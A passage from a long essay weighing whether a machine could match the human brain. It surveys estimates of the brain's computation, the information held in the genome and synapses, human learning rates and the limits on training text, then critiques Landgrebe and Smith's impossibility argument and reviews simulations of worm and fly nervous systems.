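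A bound on FLOP/s therefore also requires assuming that imitating the brain takes no more than about one FLOP for each bit that the brain has the energy to erase. Several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that it takes far fewer than that, and evidence about neurons gives them some support. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for the information they handle. An axon also spends energy along its whole length to carry a spike, which transmits a signal without computing anything.

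Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the bound, but he does not consider the method conclusive. The persuasive part of the case is that neurons are wasteful, which does not depend very directly on Landauer's principle. The 20 watts alone show only that some physical device can do the work on that much power, not how many FLOPs a digital computer would need to do it.

### Comparing how fast information moves

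Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly. The method assumes that a well-designed machine balances computing and communication, because processors sit idle if data reach them too slowly. If so, the rate at which a brain moves information is a clue to how much it computes.

Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's capacity to move information is comparable to or lower than that of the V100, a graphics chip that performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. By analogy, the brain would need 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

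AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's computation using a standard supercomputer test that measures how many links a machine can follow per second while searching a random network. Counting each spike through a synapse as one link followed, the group estimated that the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link followed per second. At the same ratio, the brain would perform between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

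The results differ by a factor of at least a hundred. The ratio of 500 or 600 reflects what engineers wanted from those supercomputers, and the brain may have evolved a different one. Carlsmith had not vetted either calculation and presented them as starting points for others.

### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does. He saw less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. Both judgements assume the right software, which "may be very hard to create". He stressed that experts had reached no consensus, and that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary.

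A computer that could run such software might still be much too slow to train it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture. Training it took about 10^19 FLOPs, a billion times as many.

### Computation inside a single neuron

The best-known argument for a higher figure is that a neuron may do a lot of computing before it fires. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, estimated about 10^21 FLOP/s in 2015 by including computation in dendrites and other parts of the neuron. His estimate is a million times Carlsmith's central figure. At 10^15 spikes through synapses a second, it works out to a million FLOPs per spike through a synapse.

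Dendrites do more than pass signals along. Their membranes have voltage-sensitive channels and can produce spikes, so two inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a different effect from the same two inputs on separate branches. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies.

Carlsmith uses a toy neuron with 1,000 inputs to show why modeling dendrites need not take much more computation. A model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOPs: 1,000 to add up the inputs and 10 to apply one non-linear operation, such as a threshold, to the total. A model with ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own threshold before the cell body combines the results, needs only 1,120. A branching tree cannot have more junctions than inputs, so even a model that applies a threshold at every junction needs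 only about eleven times as many FLOPs as the simplest one.

Carlsmith points out a gap in this argument. It compares two models that both perform every calculation at every time step, whereas his main estimate counts a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. If the model had to recalculate every branch each millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise the total by a similar factor. Dendrites could therefore raise the estimate from 10^14 or 10^15 to 10^17 or 10^18, which is still short of 10^21.

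In a study circulated in 2020 and published in 2021, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, which they fed with random inputs. To predict the model's spikes to the millisecond, they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. The best network also accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the model's voltage.

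Carlsmith estimates that the first layer performs about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, and the other six layers perform 3.4 million. Each step takes two FLOPs, so one cell requires nearly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. Running the detailed cell model itself for every neuron would take more computation, perhaps 10^24 FLOP/s.

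The researchers also found that the neuron is hard to imitate because of how one type of receptor, the NMDA receptor, responds. When they removed the currents that pass through these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the neuron. A model that leaves these receptors out might be missing part of what the neuron does.

There are good reasons not to treat the result as a measure of how much computation a neuron performs. The researchers said that their network was an upper bound and that a much smaller one might be enough. They also required a very exact match to individual spikes and voltages, and nobody has shown that thinking depends on those. Most importantly, the effort needed to predict a system doesn't measure what the system can compute. For example, predicting a hurricane can be hard even with a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane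 to run the supercomputer's other programs.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would avoid this last problem: teach a living neuron to do something their network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

### The case for about 10^14

The calculation that gave Carlsmith his range can also give a lower estimate. AI Impacts puts the number of synapses at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, near the bottom of the range he used. At one spike per second, which is already high, and one FLOP per spike, the brain performs about 2 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At a tenth of that firing rate, it performs well below 10^14 FLOP/s.

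Even one FLOP per spike may overestimate the computation the brain performs. Suppose that a branch of a dendrite responds only when several inputs arrive together, and that the neuron fires when any of its branches responds. A computer can imitate this with a few "and" and "or" operations, which take less computation than arithmetic. If neurons work this way, dendrites make them more complicated, but simulating them still takes little computation.

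The objection Briggs's readers raised about levels of simulation also applies to Dettmers's figure and the single-neuron study. A program that models a pocket calculator transistor by transistor needs thousands of operations to work out 6 × 7, but a processor that multiplies directly needs one. If reproducing every spike is similarly wasteful, a functional equivalent could need far less computation.

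This saving requires knowing what the neurons do. We know that a calculator multiplies, but nobody can yet say what most of the cortex does. The low estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s may also be too low to cover learning. In a 2016 model, Benna and Fusi gave each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories do not quickly overwrite old ones. If a synapse had ten such variables and each needed one FLOP a hundred times a second, 10^14 synapses would need 10^17 FLOP/s. The low estimate is therefore more plausible for a machine that uses what it knows than for one that also learns as people do.

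### The distance from the molecules

Estimates of the computing power needed to do the brain's work range from 10^12 to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a more than billionfold difference. The choice of estimate can determine whether a given machine is fast enough. Fugaku, a leading supercomputer in 2020, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 400 times Carlsmith's central figure and 1/2,500 of Dettmers's.

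The spread makes less difference to the state-count argument, because simulating molecules takes far more computation still. In their study of brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that modelling the brain's protein complexes would take 10^27 FLOP/s, and modelling the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would take 4 × 10^29. Even a computer that simulated nothing and only updated each of Merkle's 2 × 10^27 bits once a second would perform two million times as many operations as Dettmers thought the brain needs.

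Some people who want to copy brains expect to need a good deal of chemistry. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, the apparent consensus was that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and the brain's metabolism. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the first would require 10^18 FLOP/s and the second 10^25. The attendees were not a random sample. But even the upper estimate is 10^18 times smaller than the computation needed to follow single molecules, and it applies to an emulation, not to a functional equivalent.

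## How much information a brain needs

Carlsmith's estimates assume that the right software is available. A defender of the state-count argument could still object that a machine might be fast enough to do a brain's work, but nobody could write down, store or teach it everything a brain contains. How hard this would be depends on whether one measures the information that specifies a newborn's brain, the information an adult's brain stores, or the information that reaches the senses during a life. These amounts can differ by a factor of a million, and writers often quote the wrong one for the argument at hand.

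### Wiring without a list

The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to hold a complete list of the connections between the worm's neurons. A table with a yes or no for every possible pair of its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million.

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumed 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection goes takes 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes. Even if every letter of the genome described wiring, its 750 megabytes would be about 600,000 times too small.

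Babies are born with brains, so the genome must contain rules for growing connections. A single rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", is enough to wire a grid of any size. Other rules match cells by the molecules on their surfaces, which growing axons use to find their targets. The cortex also seems to consist largely of repeated modules, so one description can be used many times.

Zador argued that such rules account for most of what animals do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dug. None of these animals has had the time or opportunity to learn these skills. The skills evolved, and Zador treats evolution as an outer loop of learning that ran for hundreds of millions of years across quadrillions of animals.

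### The cell that reads the genome

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil drew a bolder conclusion from the size of the genome. In 2010 he estimated that the portion describing the brain amounts to about a million lines of program code. He started from about 800 million bytes for the whole genome, removed the repeated sequences to reach 50 million, and assigned half of those, 25 million bytes, to the brain.

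The biologist PZ Myers replied that Kurzweil did not understand the brain. A genome is more like a set of molecular tools, with conditions on when to use each, than a design. The brain takes shape only as cells respond to one another and to their surroundings over months of growth. A commenter in an online discussion of the dispute restated the objection, saying that DNA is a short description only for a reader that already has cells, chemistry and a womb, and that Kurzweil had kept that complexity "off the books". By the same reasoning, Wikipedia fits in one bit if the code already includes the whole of Wikipedia as one of its symbols.

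A mathematical theorem partly answers the complaint. If something can be described in n bits in one general-purpose language, it can be described in any other in at most n bits plus the length of an interpreter, which is the same whatever is being described. A computer program that grows a brain therefore need be no longer than the genome plus an interpreter for DNA, which would have to do what an egg cell and its surroundings do. But the theorem doesn't give the length of the interpreter, which might be far longer than the genome.

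The best answer to Myers is that little of the interpreter can be specific to human brains. The machinery that reads DNA in a brain cell also works in the liver, and very similar machinery builds mice and oak trees. Whatever evolution established about wiring a brain also had to pass from parents to children, and most of what they pass on that selection can preserve is DNA. The size of the genome is therefore a fair rough limit on the amount of design information specific to brains.

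The genome's size is a poor guide to how hard the program would be to write. An interpreter that simulated the chemistry of a growing embryo might be fairly short, but simulating the molecules would take far more computation than any estimate in the previous section. Programmers who want to skip the chemistry have to discover the wiring rules some other way, and even a short set of rules can be very hard to find. Kurzweil replied to Myers that he had meant only to bound the complexity of the design, not to suggest working out the brain's design from the genome. That bound is enough to answer the state-count argument, because it shows that an organ with 10^14 connections can grow from an egg and less than a gigabyte of DNA.

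### Networks grown from small genomes

Zador and three colleagues later tested whether short descriptions can produce working artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they paired a large network, which performs a task, with a much smaller one that serves as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons as input and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons generates the large network.

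The researchers trained the two in alternation. The large network practised its task for a while, and the small one then learned to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. Its imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. With handwritten digits they went through 500 rounds. They then tested large networks fresh from the small one, before any further practice:

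| Task | Compression | Score before practice | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on each. In the video game BeamRider, the generated network played almost as well as a trained one at about 3,500-fold compression. For a simulated cheetah learning to run, the researchers report near-final performance at only 4.9-fold compression.

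Networks given a good start began at a higher level, then improved at the same pace as any other network at that level. The small network trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. The one trained on photographs prepared a network to read house numbers, and it worked as well as directly copying all the trained connections while passing on 92 times fewer values. Ordinary training often taught the cheetah to tumble or slide along on its back, while the compressed networks produced a normal run, which adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

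These ratios are still far below the roughly 600,000 that a human brain requires, and the largest of the game and digit networks had 3.3 million connections, compared with about 10^14 in the brain. The ratio can grow with network size, because the smallest workable genome in this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but nobody has shown this growth in the ratio for anything like human abilities. The method also has an advantage over evolution, because it writes what the large network learned directly back into the genome.

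### What the synapses could hold

The genome does not contain what a person learns. Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores this mainly in the strengths of its synapses, so the number of different strengths a synapse can reliably take limits how much the brain can store.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated that number from electron-microscope images of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Sometimes an axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses have received the same signals from the axon and the dendrite, so if experience sets their strength, they should be equally strong. The researchers measured strength by the volume of the spine, the small bump on which the synapse sits. In 17 such pairs, the volumes typically varied by only about 8 per cent around the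 pair's average.

Across all the synapses, the largest spine had 60 times the volume of the smallest. For two sizes to be distinguishable 69 per cent of the time, one has to be about 17 per cent larger than the other. The number of steps of that size in a 60-fold range is

log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

and the base-2 logarithm of 26 is 4.7, so each synapse can hold 4.7 bits. A stricter standard of 76 per cent lowers this only to 4.5. In a 2024 reanalysis with different mathematics, Samavat and colleagues arrived at 4.1 to 4.6. A synapse cannot record a single moment this finely, however. Spikes often fail to release any transmitter, so Bartol and colleagues calculated that it would have to average over 2 to 22 minutes of signals arriving once a second.

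At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes, and 10^15 synapses hold about 590 terabytes. This estimate extrapolates from a handful of synapse pairs in one region of the rat brain to the whole human brain, and a larger map of mouse visual cortex suggests it may be too high. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* describes the size of a synapse in that map as the sum of an on-or-off part and a graded part. When two synapses join the same two cells, only their on-or-off parts tend to match. If the graded part is mostly random drift, a synapse of this type stores at most about one bit. At one bit each, 10^14 synapses would hold 12.5 terabytes.

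Emulating a particular brain would also require recording where its connections go. At 37 bits for each connection's target and 4.7 bits for its strength, the record comes to about 4.2 × 10^15 bits, or 520 terabytes. That is about 500 billion times less than Merkle's count of the brain's molecules.

A looser estimate shows why measurement matters. The blog post *The Storage Capacity of Neural Systems* took 10^13 synapses as a rough lower limit and 10^26 molecules as an upper limit, then chose 10^20 bits, roughly midway between them in orders of magnitude. That is 200,000 times what the rat synapses imply, and there is no more biological evidence for the midpoint than for any other number in the range.

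The synaptic total is an upper limit only if memory is stored in the synapses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (2026) raises the possibility, which it labels as speculation, that some long-term memories, perhaps all of them, are stored in the way DNA folds inside a neuron's nucleus. If that is right, the count would have to include this other store, though the total amount of memory would not necessarily be larger.

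### What people can be shown to remember

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist Rolf Landauer, of the energy limit) asked how much information people would need to have retained to do as well as they do on memory tests. A memory contest illustrates his reasoning. The record holder in an event called 5 Minute Binary studied pages of random ones and zeros for five minutes and later recalled 1,467 of them correctly. Each digit is one bit, so the performance demonstrates 1,467 bits of memory, regardless of how the synapses stored them.

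Landauer drew on experiments with text, pictures and other material, and found that people retained no more than a couple of bits per second of study. Over a lifetime, with an allowance for forgetting, this comes to about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

The rat's synapses imply a capacity almost 500,000 times larger. The two results are compatible, because a store can be much larger than the knowledge one can get out of it. A photograph of a printed page may take up several megabytes, when the words on it need only a few thousand bytes. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* describes a further limit for brains. An observer who could inspect each synapse directly could recover everything its strength and position encode, but a brain can use only what it can retrieve reliably through the firing of its own neurons, which may be much less.

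Landauer's tests used words and pictures, so they also did not measure physical skills such as riding a bicycle, or the seeing and moving that many synapses support. His estimate of 10^9 bits is therefore probably too low for everything a person has learned. It is still evidence against the idea that a human-level machine has to be taught hundreds of terabytes of knowledge, because most of the difference between the two figures comes from how brains store information.

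### Ten bits a second

A brain has to take in knowledge before it can store it. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected measurements of how fast people process information and concluded that the rate is about 10 bits a second.

Their main example is typing. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Treating every key as equally likely would give several times as much, but typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when the text is random. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which is about 10 bits because the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is close to 10.

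The rate counts only differences that affect the result. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out, pressing a different key changes the text, but pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not. Some of the other activities in the collection are these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
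| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognizing objects in half a second | 30–50 |

The figure of about 10 bits a second loosely summarises a list of rates that run up to 50, but a factor of five hardly matters when the senses take in so much more. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a hundred million times as much information as behaviour uses, and they say that nobody has explained the difference.

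Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. At 10 bits a second, someone who never slept would take in 6.3 × 10^9 bits, or 790 megabytes. Someone who slept eight hours a night would take in about 530 megabytes, so by this measure a twenty-year-old has learned less than the genome could hold. A century of learning without sleep would come to under 4 gigabytes.

Critics have mostly accepted the rate for deliberate tasks but questioned what it leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the signals people use unconsciously to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculated that describing the body's movement as 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, ten times a second,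 takes about 465 bits a second.

That sum makes the same mistake as counting the keys on the keyboard. It assumes that every joint could be in any position at any moment, but a knee that is bent now will almost certainly be near the same angle a tenth of a second later. The true figure for posture must be lower, although it could easily exceed 10.

A more serious objection to the lifetime total is that people may learn a great deal without noticing. In response, Zheng and Meister point to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly reorganized. Edges in ordinary surroundings lie at all angles across 180 degrees, but the kittens saw only a 40-degree range. Even perfect adaptation would therefore amount to log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister argue that other statistics of natural scenes are just as compact, because those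 statistics are much the same everywhere in the visual field.

The calculation works for the angles of edges, but seeing also involves recognizing thousands of things. The compressed network that sorted photographs into ten categories still used about 15,000 numbers. A better method might need fewer, but a handful of bits seems unlikely to be enough. Unconscious learning could well add to the 530 megabytes, but nobody has measured how much.

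### What the eyes deliver

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has used much larger numbers to make a different point. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, with two million optic nerve fibres each carrying 10 bytes a second, has taken in about 10^15 bytes. That is about fifty times as much data as the largest language models of the time had trained on. In later talks he assumed only one byte a second per fibre, which gives 10^14 bytes, roughly the same amount as the models' training data.

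The physiology fits his earlier rate. Zheng and Meister estimate that a million fibres leave each eye, that strong stimuli can make them fire 50 times a second, and that each spike carries about 2 bits. This gives 100 million bits a second for each eye, or about 12 bytes a second for each fibre. But they treat this rate as an upper limit, since the fibres do not fire that fast all day.

LeCun counted the data available to learn from, whereas the figure of 10 bits a second measures what people demonstrably use. A learner may need to see far more data than it keeps. In the handwritten digits example, the training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, or about 47 megabytes at one byte a pixel. The small network that scored 94 per cent has 1,973 numbers, which fit in 8 kilobytes.

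The raw byte count also overstates how much there is to learn, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. Visual experience may help people learn a great deal, but general intelligence does not require it, since people who are blind from birth learn to reason, talk and work without any of the 10^15 bytes of visual data.

### Whether the text will run out

Language models are trained on far more text than anyone could read or hear. Alibaba reported that it trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 27 trillion words. Someone who listened to speech at 160 words a minute for every waking minute of twenty years would hear 1.1 billion words. The models' training text was more than 20,000 times as long, and real people hear far less speech than this hypothetical listener.

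Poor learning doesn't explain all of the difference. Such a model learns dozens of languages and more law, medicine and programming than any one person knows. A child has a body, other people to ask, and a brain that evolution has already wired. Zador therefore suggests counting a network's training as evolution and learning combined.

The information a newborn inherits from evolution is limited, however, because almost all of it comes through the genome, which holds 750 megabytes. This head start may be decisive, because those particular bits were so hard for evolution to find. But it would fit on a memory stick, so a shortage of storage or text cannot be what keeps a machine from having an equivalent.

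But the supply of text is finite. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. That stock is only about eight times what Qwen3 used, and they expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

Developers can get more out of a limited supply of text. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on fresh text. In 2025 Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied training with plentiful computing power but little text. By combining several models and limiting more strongly how much each memorized its training text, they needed only about a fifth of the data to match standard training. They worked with only 200 million tokens, so the saving may not carry over to the largest models.

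For some subjects, a machine can produce its own material to learn from. A program that has the rules of Go can play itself indefinitely, and one that writes software or proofs can often check whether they work. Self-play can't supply facts about the world, such as what a particular customer ordered last Tuesday, because someone or something has to observe them.

A data shortage could therefore slow progress with current methods of building language models, and perhaps stall it in fields where nobody can check the answers automatically. It cannot rule out a human-level machine, since every competent adult has learned from a tiny fraction as much text as these models train on. Engineers lack a method that learns as much from as little, and how long it will take to find one does not depend on how many states a brain has.

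## How closely a machine must copy a brain

A defender of the state-count argument could stop counting and argue that a brain is the wrong kind of thing for a computer to imitate, however much storage, speed and data the computer has. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make this case at book length. Jobst Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They don't expect more memory or faster processors to help, because the obstacle they describe is a limit on what mathematics can model. Slightly shortened, their argument is this:

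1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

If this argument works, it rules out both the human-level machine and the near-omniscient one. Landgrebe and Smith call AGI impossible in a strict sense. They distinguish things that present technology cannot do, things that the laws of physics forbid, and problems that have no solution for purely mathematical reasons, and they put AGI in the third group. They hold that thoughts are physical events and that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and unlike Briggs, they don't appeal to an immaterial mind.

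### What makes a system complex

In an earlier paper, *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), Landgrebe and Smith name three differences between complex systems and "logic systems", such as telephones, cars and steam engines.

A logic system has a fixed phase space, which has one axis for each quantity that describes the system. Each point in the space is one possible state. A pendulum needs two axes, for its angle and its speed, and will never need a third. But a child who learns to swim or to play tag starts to behave in ways that need new axes, and a model built on the old ones cannot represent this behavior.

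A logic system is also ergodic, which means that in the long run it spends time in each region of its phase space in proportion to the region's size. A gas molecule bouncing around a box spends half its time in the left half, so a long enough record of its past is a good guide to its future. Children's behaviour in a playground is not ergodic, because any pattern in their games can change at any moment. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of such behaviour is representative, and that a program trained on recorded conversations will soon encounter one it cannot handle.

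Finally, a logic system works in much the same way wherever it is. For example, the planets would keep to their orbits if the whole solar system were a few light weeks closer to the next star. But a complex system's behavior depends on its context. A housefly, for example, flies erratically when it gets caught behind a window pane.

The book extends the list to seven properties, which Simon (2023) sets out in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. The additions include chaos and a steady supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down.

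Every living organism counts as complex by these criteria, so the argument applies to other organisms as well as people. Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that machines cannot have even the general intelligence of a crow, and in their paper they extend this to a bee. The paper's standard for intelligence comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots that could move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to survive and reproduce. AI researchers more often define intelligence as the ability to collect rewards across many environments. Landgrebe and Smith think this definition does not capture even the intelligence of a fruit fly, whose rewards follow no pattern that anyone could write down in advance.

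These properties do not clearly prevent a computer from modelling a system. A coin tossed once and left on a table forever is not ergodic, because it spends all its time on one side, yet a program of a few lines models it perfectly. Programs can also add new quantities as they run, as an online game does whenever its designers invent a new kind of object. Simon, a philosopher, argues that some digital systems may have all seven properties, and gives as examples neural networks during training and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Landgrebe and Smith answered that a program's output can resemble that of a complex system without the program being one. That may be true, but a human-level machine only needs to produce the right output.

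Landgrebe and Smith's steam engine example further weakens their argument. They note that an engine is a complex system if we count the energy lost in its boiler, but they still class it as a logic system because those losses don't matter to its main function. One could say the same of a brain. Its chemistry is complex in their sense, but we would have to find out whether thinking depends on that complexity or only happens alongside it, as the motion of the pistons does.

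The paper also gives the example of a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco, which it says faces situations that no training data can represent, such as a flock of birds flying low over the road while a child runs after a ball. Waymo has carried paying passengers there without a driver since 2023. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities, the company's own researchers reported roughly 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Nobody should call the cars generally intelligent, since they keep to areas that Waymo has mapped and can ask staff for advice, but they do cope with the traffic.

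### Practical and mathematical impossibility

The most detailed reply to the book is *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* by William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university. Rapaport makes two main objections. The first is that the book claims a mathematical impossibility without proving one.

The halting problem shows what such a proof looks like. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could use it to write a second program that runs forever if the first predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the first program cannot exist.

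Landgrebe and Smith go through the known types of mathematical model and argue that each fails for complex systems, but they do not derive a contradiction of this kind from the idea of AGI. At best their argument shows that present methods fail, and they limit their claim in the 2021 paper to "the mathematics which exists today". To rule out future methods, they argue in the book that a new method would have to be a greater advance than the calculus, and that physicists as eminent as Feynman and Heisenberg thought no such advance would ever come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and suggests that physicists before Newton could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand motion.

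His other objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. People drive imperfectly, miss puns and sometimes respond badly in emergencies, and a machine that did no worse would still match them. Every model leaves things out, which is partly why models are useful. Tracking every atom of the gas in a balloon would give the balloonist a great deal of information but wouldn't show him how to fly it. People also get by on very incomplete models of their surroundings.

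Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said that nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, even a parrot that solves a new problem at the first attempt while foraging. They wrote that mathematics can describe only regularities, and added that this limit comes from the foundations of human mathematical skill, which are almost certainly biological.

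That last remark conflicts with the book's claim that the impossibility of AGI has nothing to do with shortcomings in hardware, software or human brains. If the obstacle is that people are not good enough at mathematics, then AGI may be very hard for us to build, but it is not impossible in the way that solving the halting problem is.

They also disagreed about turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, which is the book's example of a simple complex system that mathematicians have failed to master. Rapaport asked what it had to do with cognition. The answer was that turbulence fills the brain's blood vessels and that the brain's electrical activity is similar. Blood moves too slowly through the brain's small vessels to become turbulent, but even if it did, a machine that copied the brain might not need to model it. The air that a fan blows across a computer chip is turbulent, and engineers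 can copy everything the chip computes without modelling that air.

The revised edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument, adds a chapter on the limits of physics and a discussion of practical know-how, and extends the case to large language models. In their reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith called these models narrow AI because a model only computes the most likely continuation of a text and responds only to topics its training material covers.

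Their earlier predictions about conversation have held up poorly, though. The 2021 paper called it an unreachable goal to build a program that responds as spontaneously as people do over a longer period. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, people held five-minute text conversations with a human and a program side by side and had to say which was the human. When the language model GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, they picked it 73 per cent of the time. Five minutes is short, and the result does not show that the model understood the people it talked to. Still, a model trained on samples of conversation was able to handle new conversations.

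### A worm, a fly and a piece of a mouse

Experiments can test whether a model of a nervous system works at a given level of exactness. The obvious animal to start with is the worm *C. elegans*, Carlsmith's example of a nervous system that biologists had mapped but nobody had simulated well.

One reason is that the map shows where the connections are but not how strong they are or, in most cases, whether they excite or inhibit the next cell. Another is that some signals don't travel along the connections. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted. Some cells responded to neurons that had no direct connection to them, because neurons also signal by releasing peptides. In mutant worms that release these peptides poorly,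 many of the signals disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) have since modelled 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail. They adjusted the connections until the activity of pairs of simulated neurons rose and fell together much as it does in recordings from real worms. They then attached the network to a simulated body with muscles, and the simulated worm wriggled towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do. It does little else, and many other settings of the connections might have worked as well. This gives some support to Landgrebe and Smith's pessimism, but the obstacles so far have been missing measurements, and none of them looks like a quantity that mathematics cannot represent.

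The fruit fly should be much harder, since its brain has hundreds of times as many neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring of one adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a deliberately crude model of almost the whole brain. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back to a resting level, and the neuron fires and resets when its voltage reaches a threshold. Firing raises or lowers the voltage of the next cell in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the direction depends on which chemical the neuron is likely to release. All the neurons follow the same rule, and the researchers could adjust only one number, the strength of a single synapse.

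When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. The model also predicted which neurons along the way matter for feeding, and the researchers checked many of these predictions by activating or silencing the same cells in living flies. They did something similar for the circuit flies use to clean their antennae. Around 90 per cent of the predictions they could check agreed with the experiments.

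That is a remarkable success for a model that leaves out the neurons' shapes, electrical synapses, peptides and all learning. For short paths from a sense organ to a muscle, the wiring and the signs of the connections seem to be most of what a model needs. But the simulated neurons stay silent until somebody stimulates them, while a real brain is always active. The model also doesn't represent hunger, and a fly that has just eaten responds to sugar quite differently from a hungry one.

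In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a video of a simulated fly body that walked, groomed itself and fed, directed by this kind of brain model. It was a demonstration rather than a published experiment. A few output neurons selected the fly's behavior and ready-made controllers then moved its legs, so the video provides little evidence about whether the wiring alone can produce a walking fly.

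Researchers can sometimes infer missing details of a brain circuit from its wiring and the task it performs. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, treating the connection strengths as unknown. They trained the network to detect motion in video, without showing it any recordings from flies. The activity of its simulated cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

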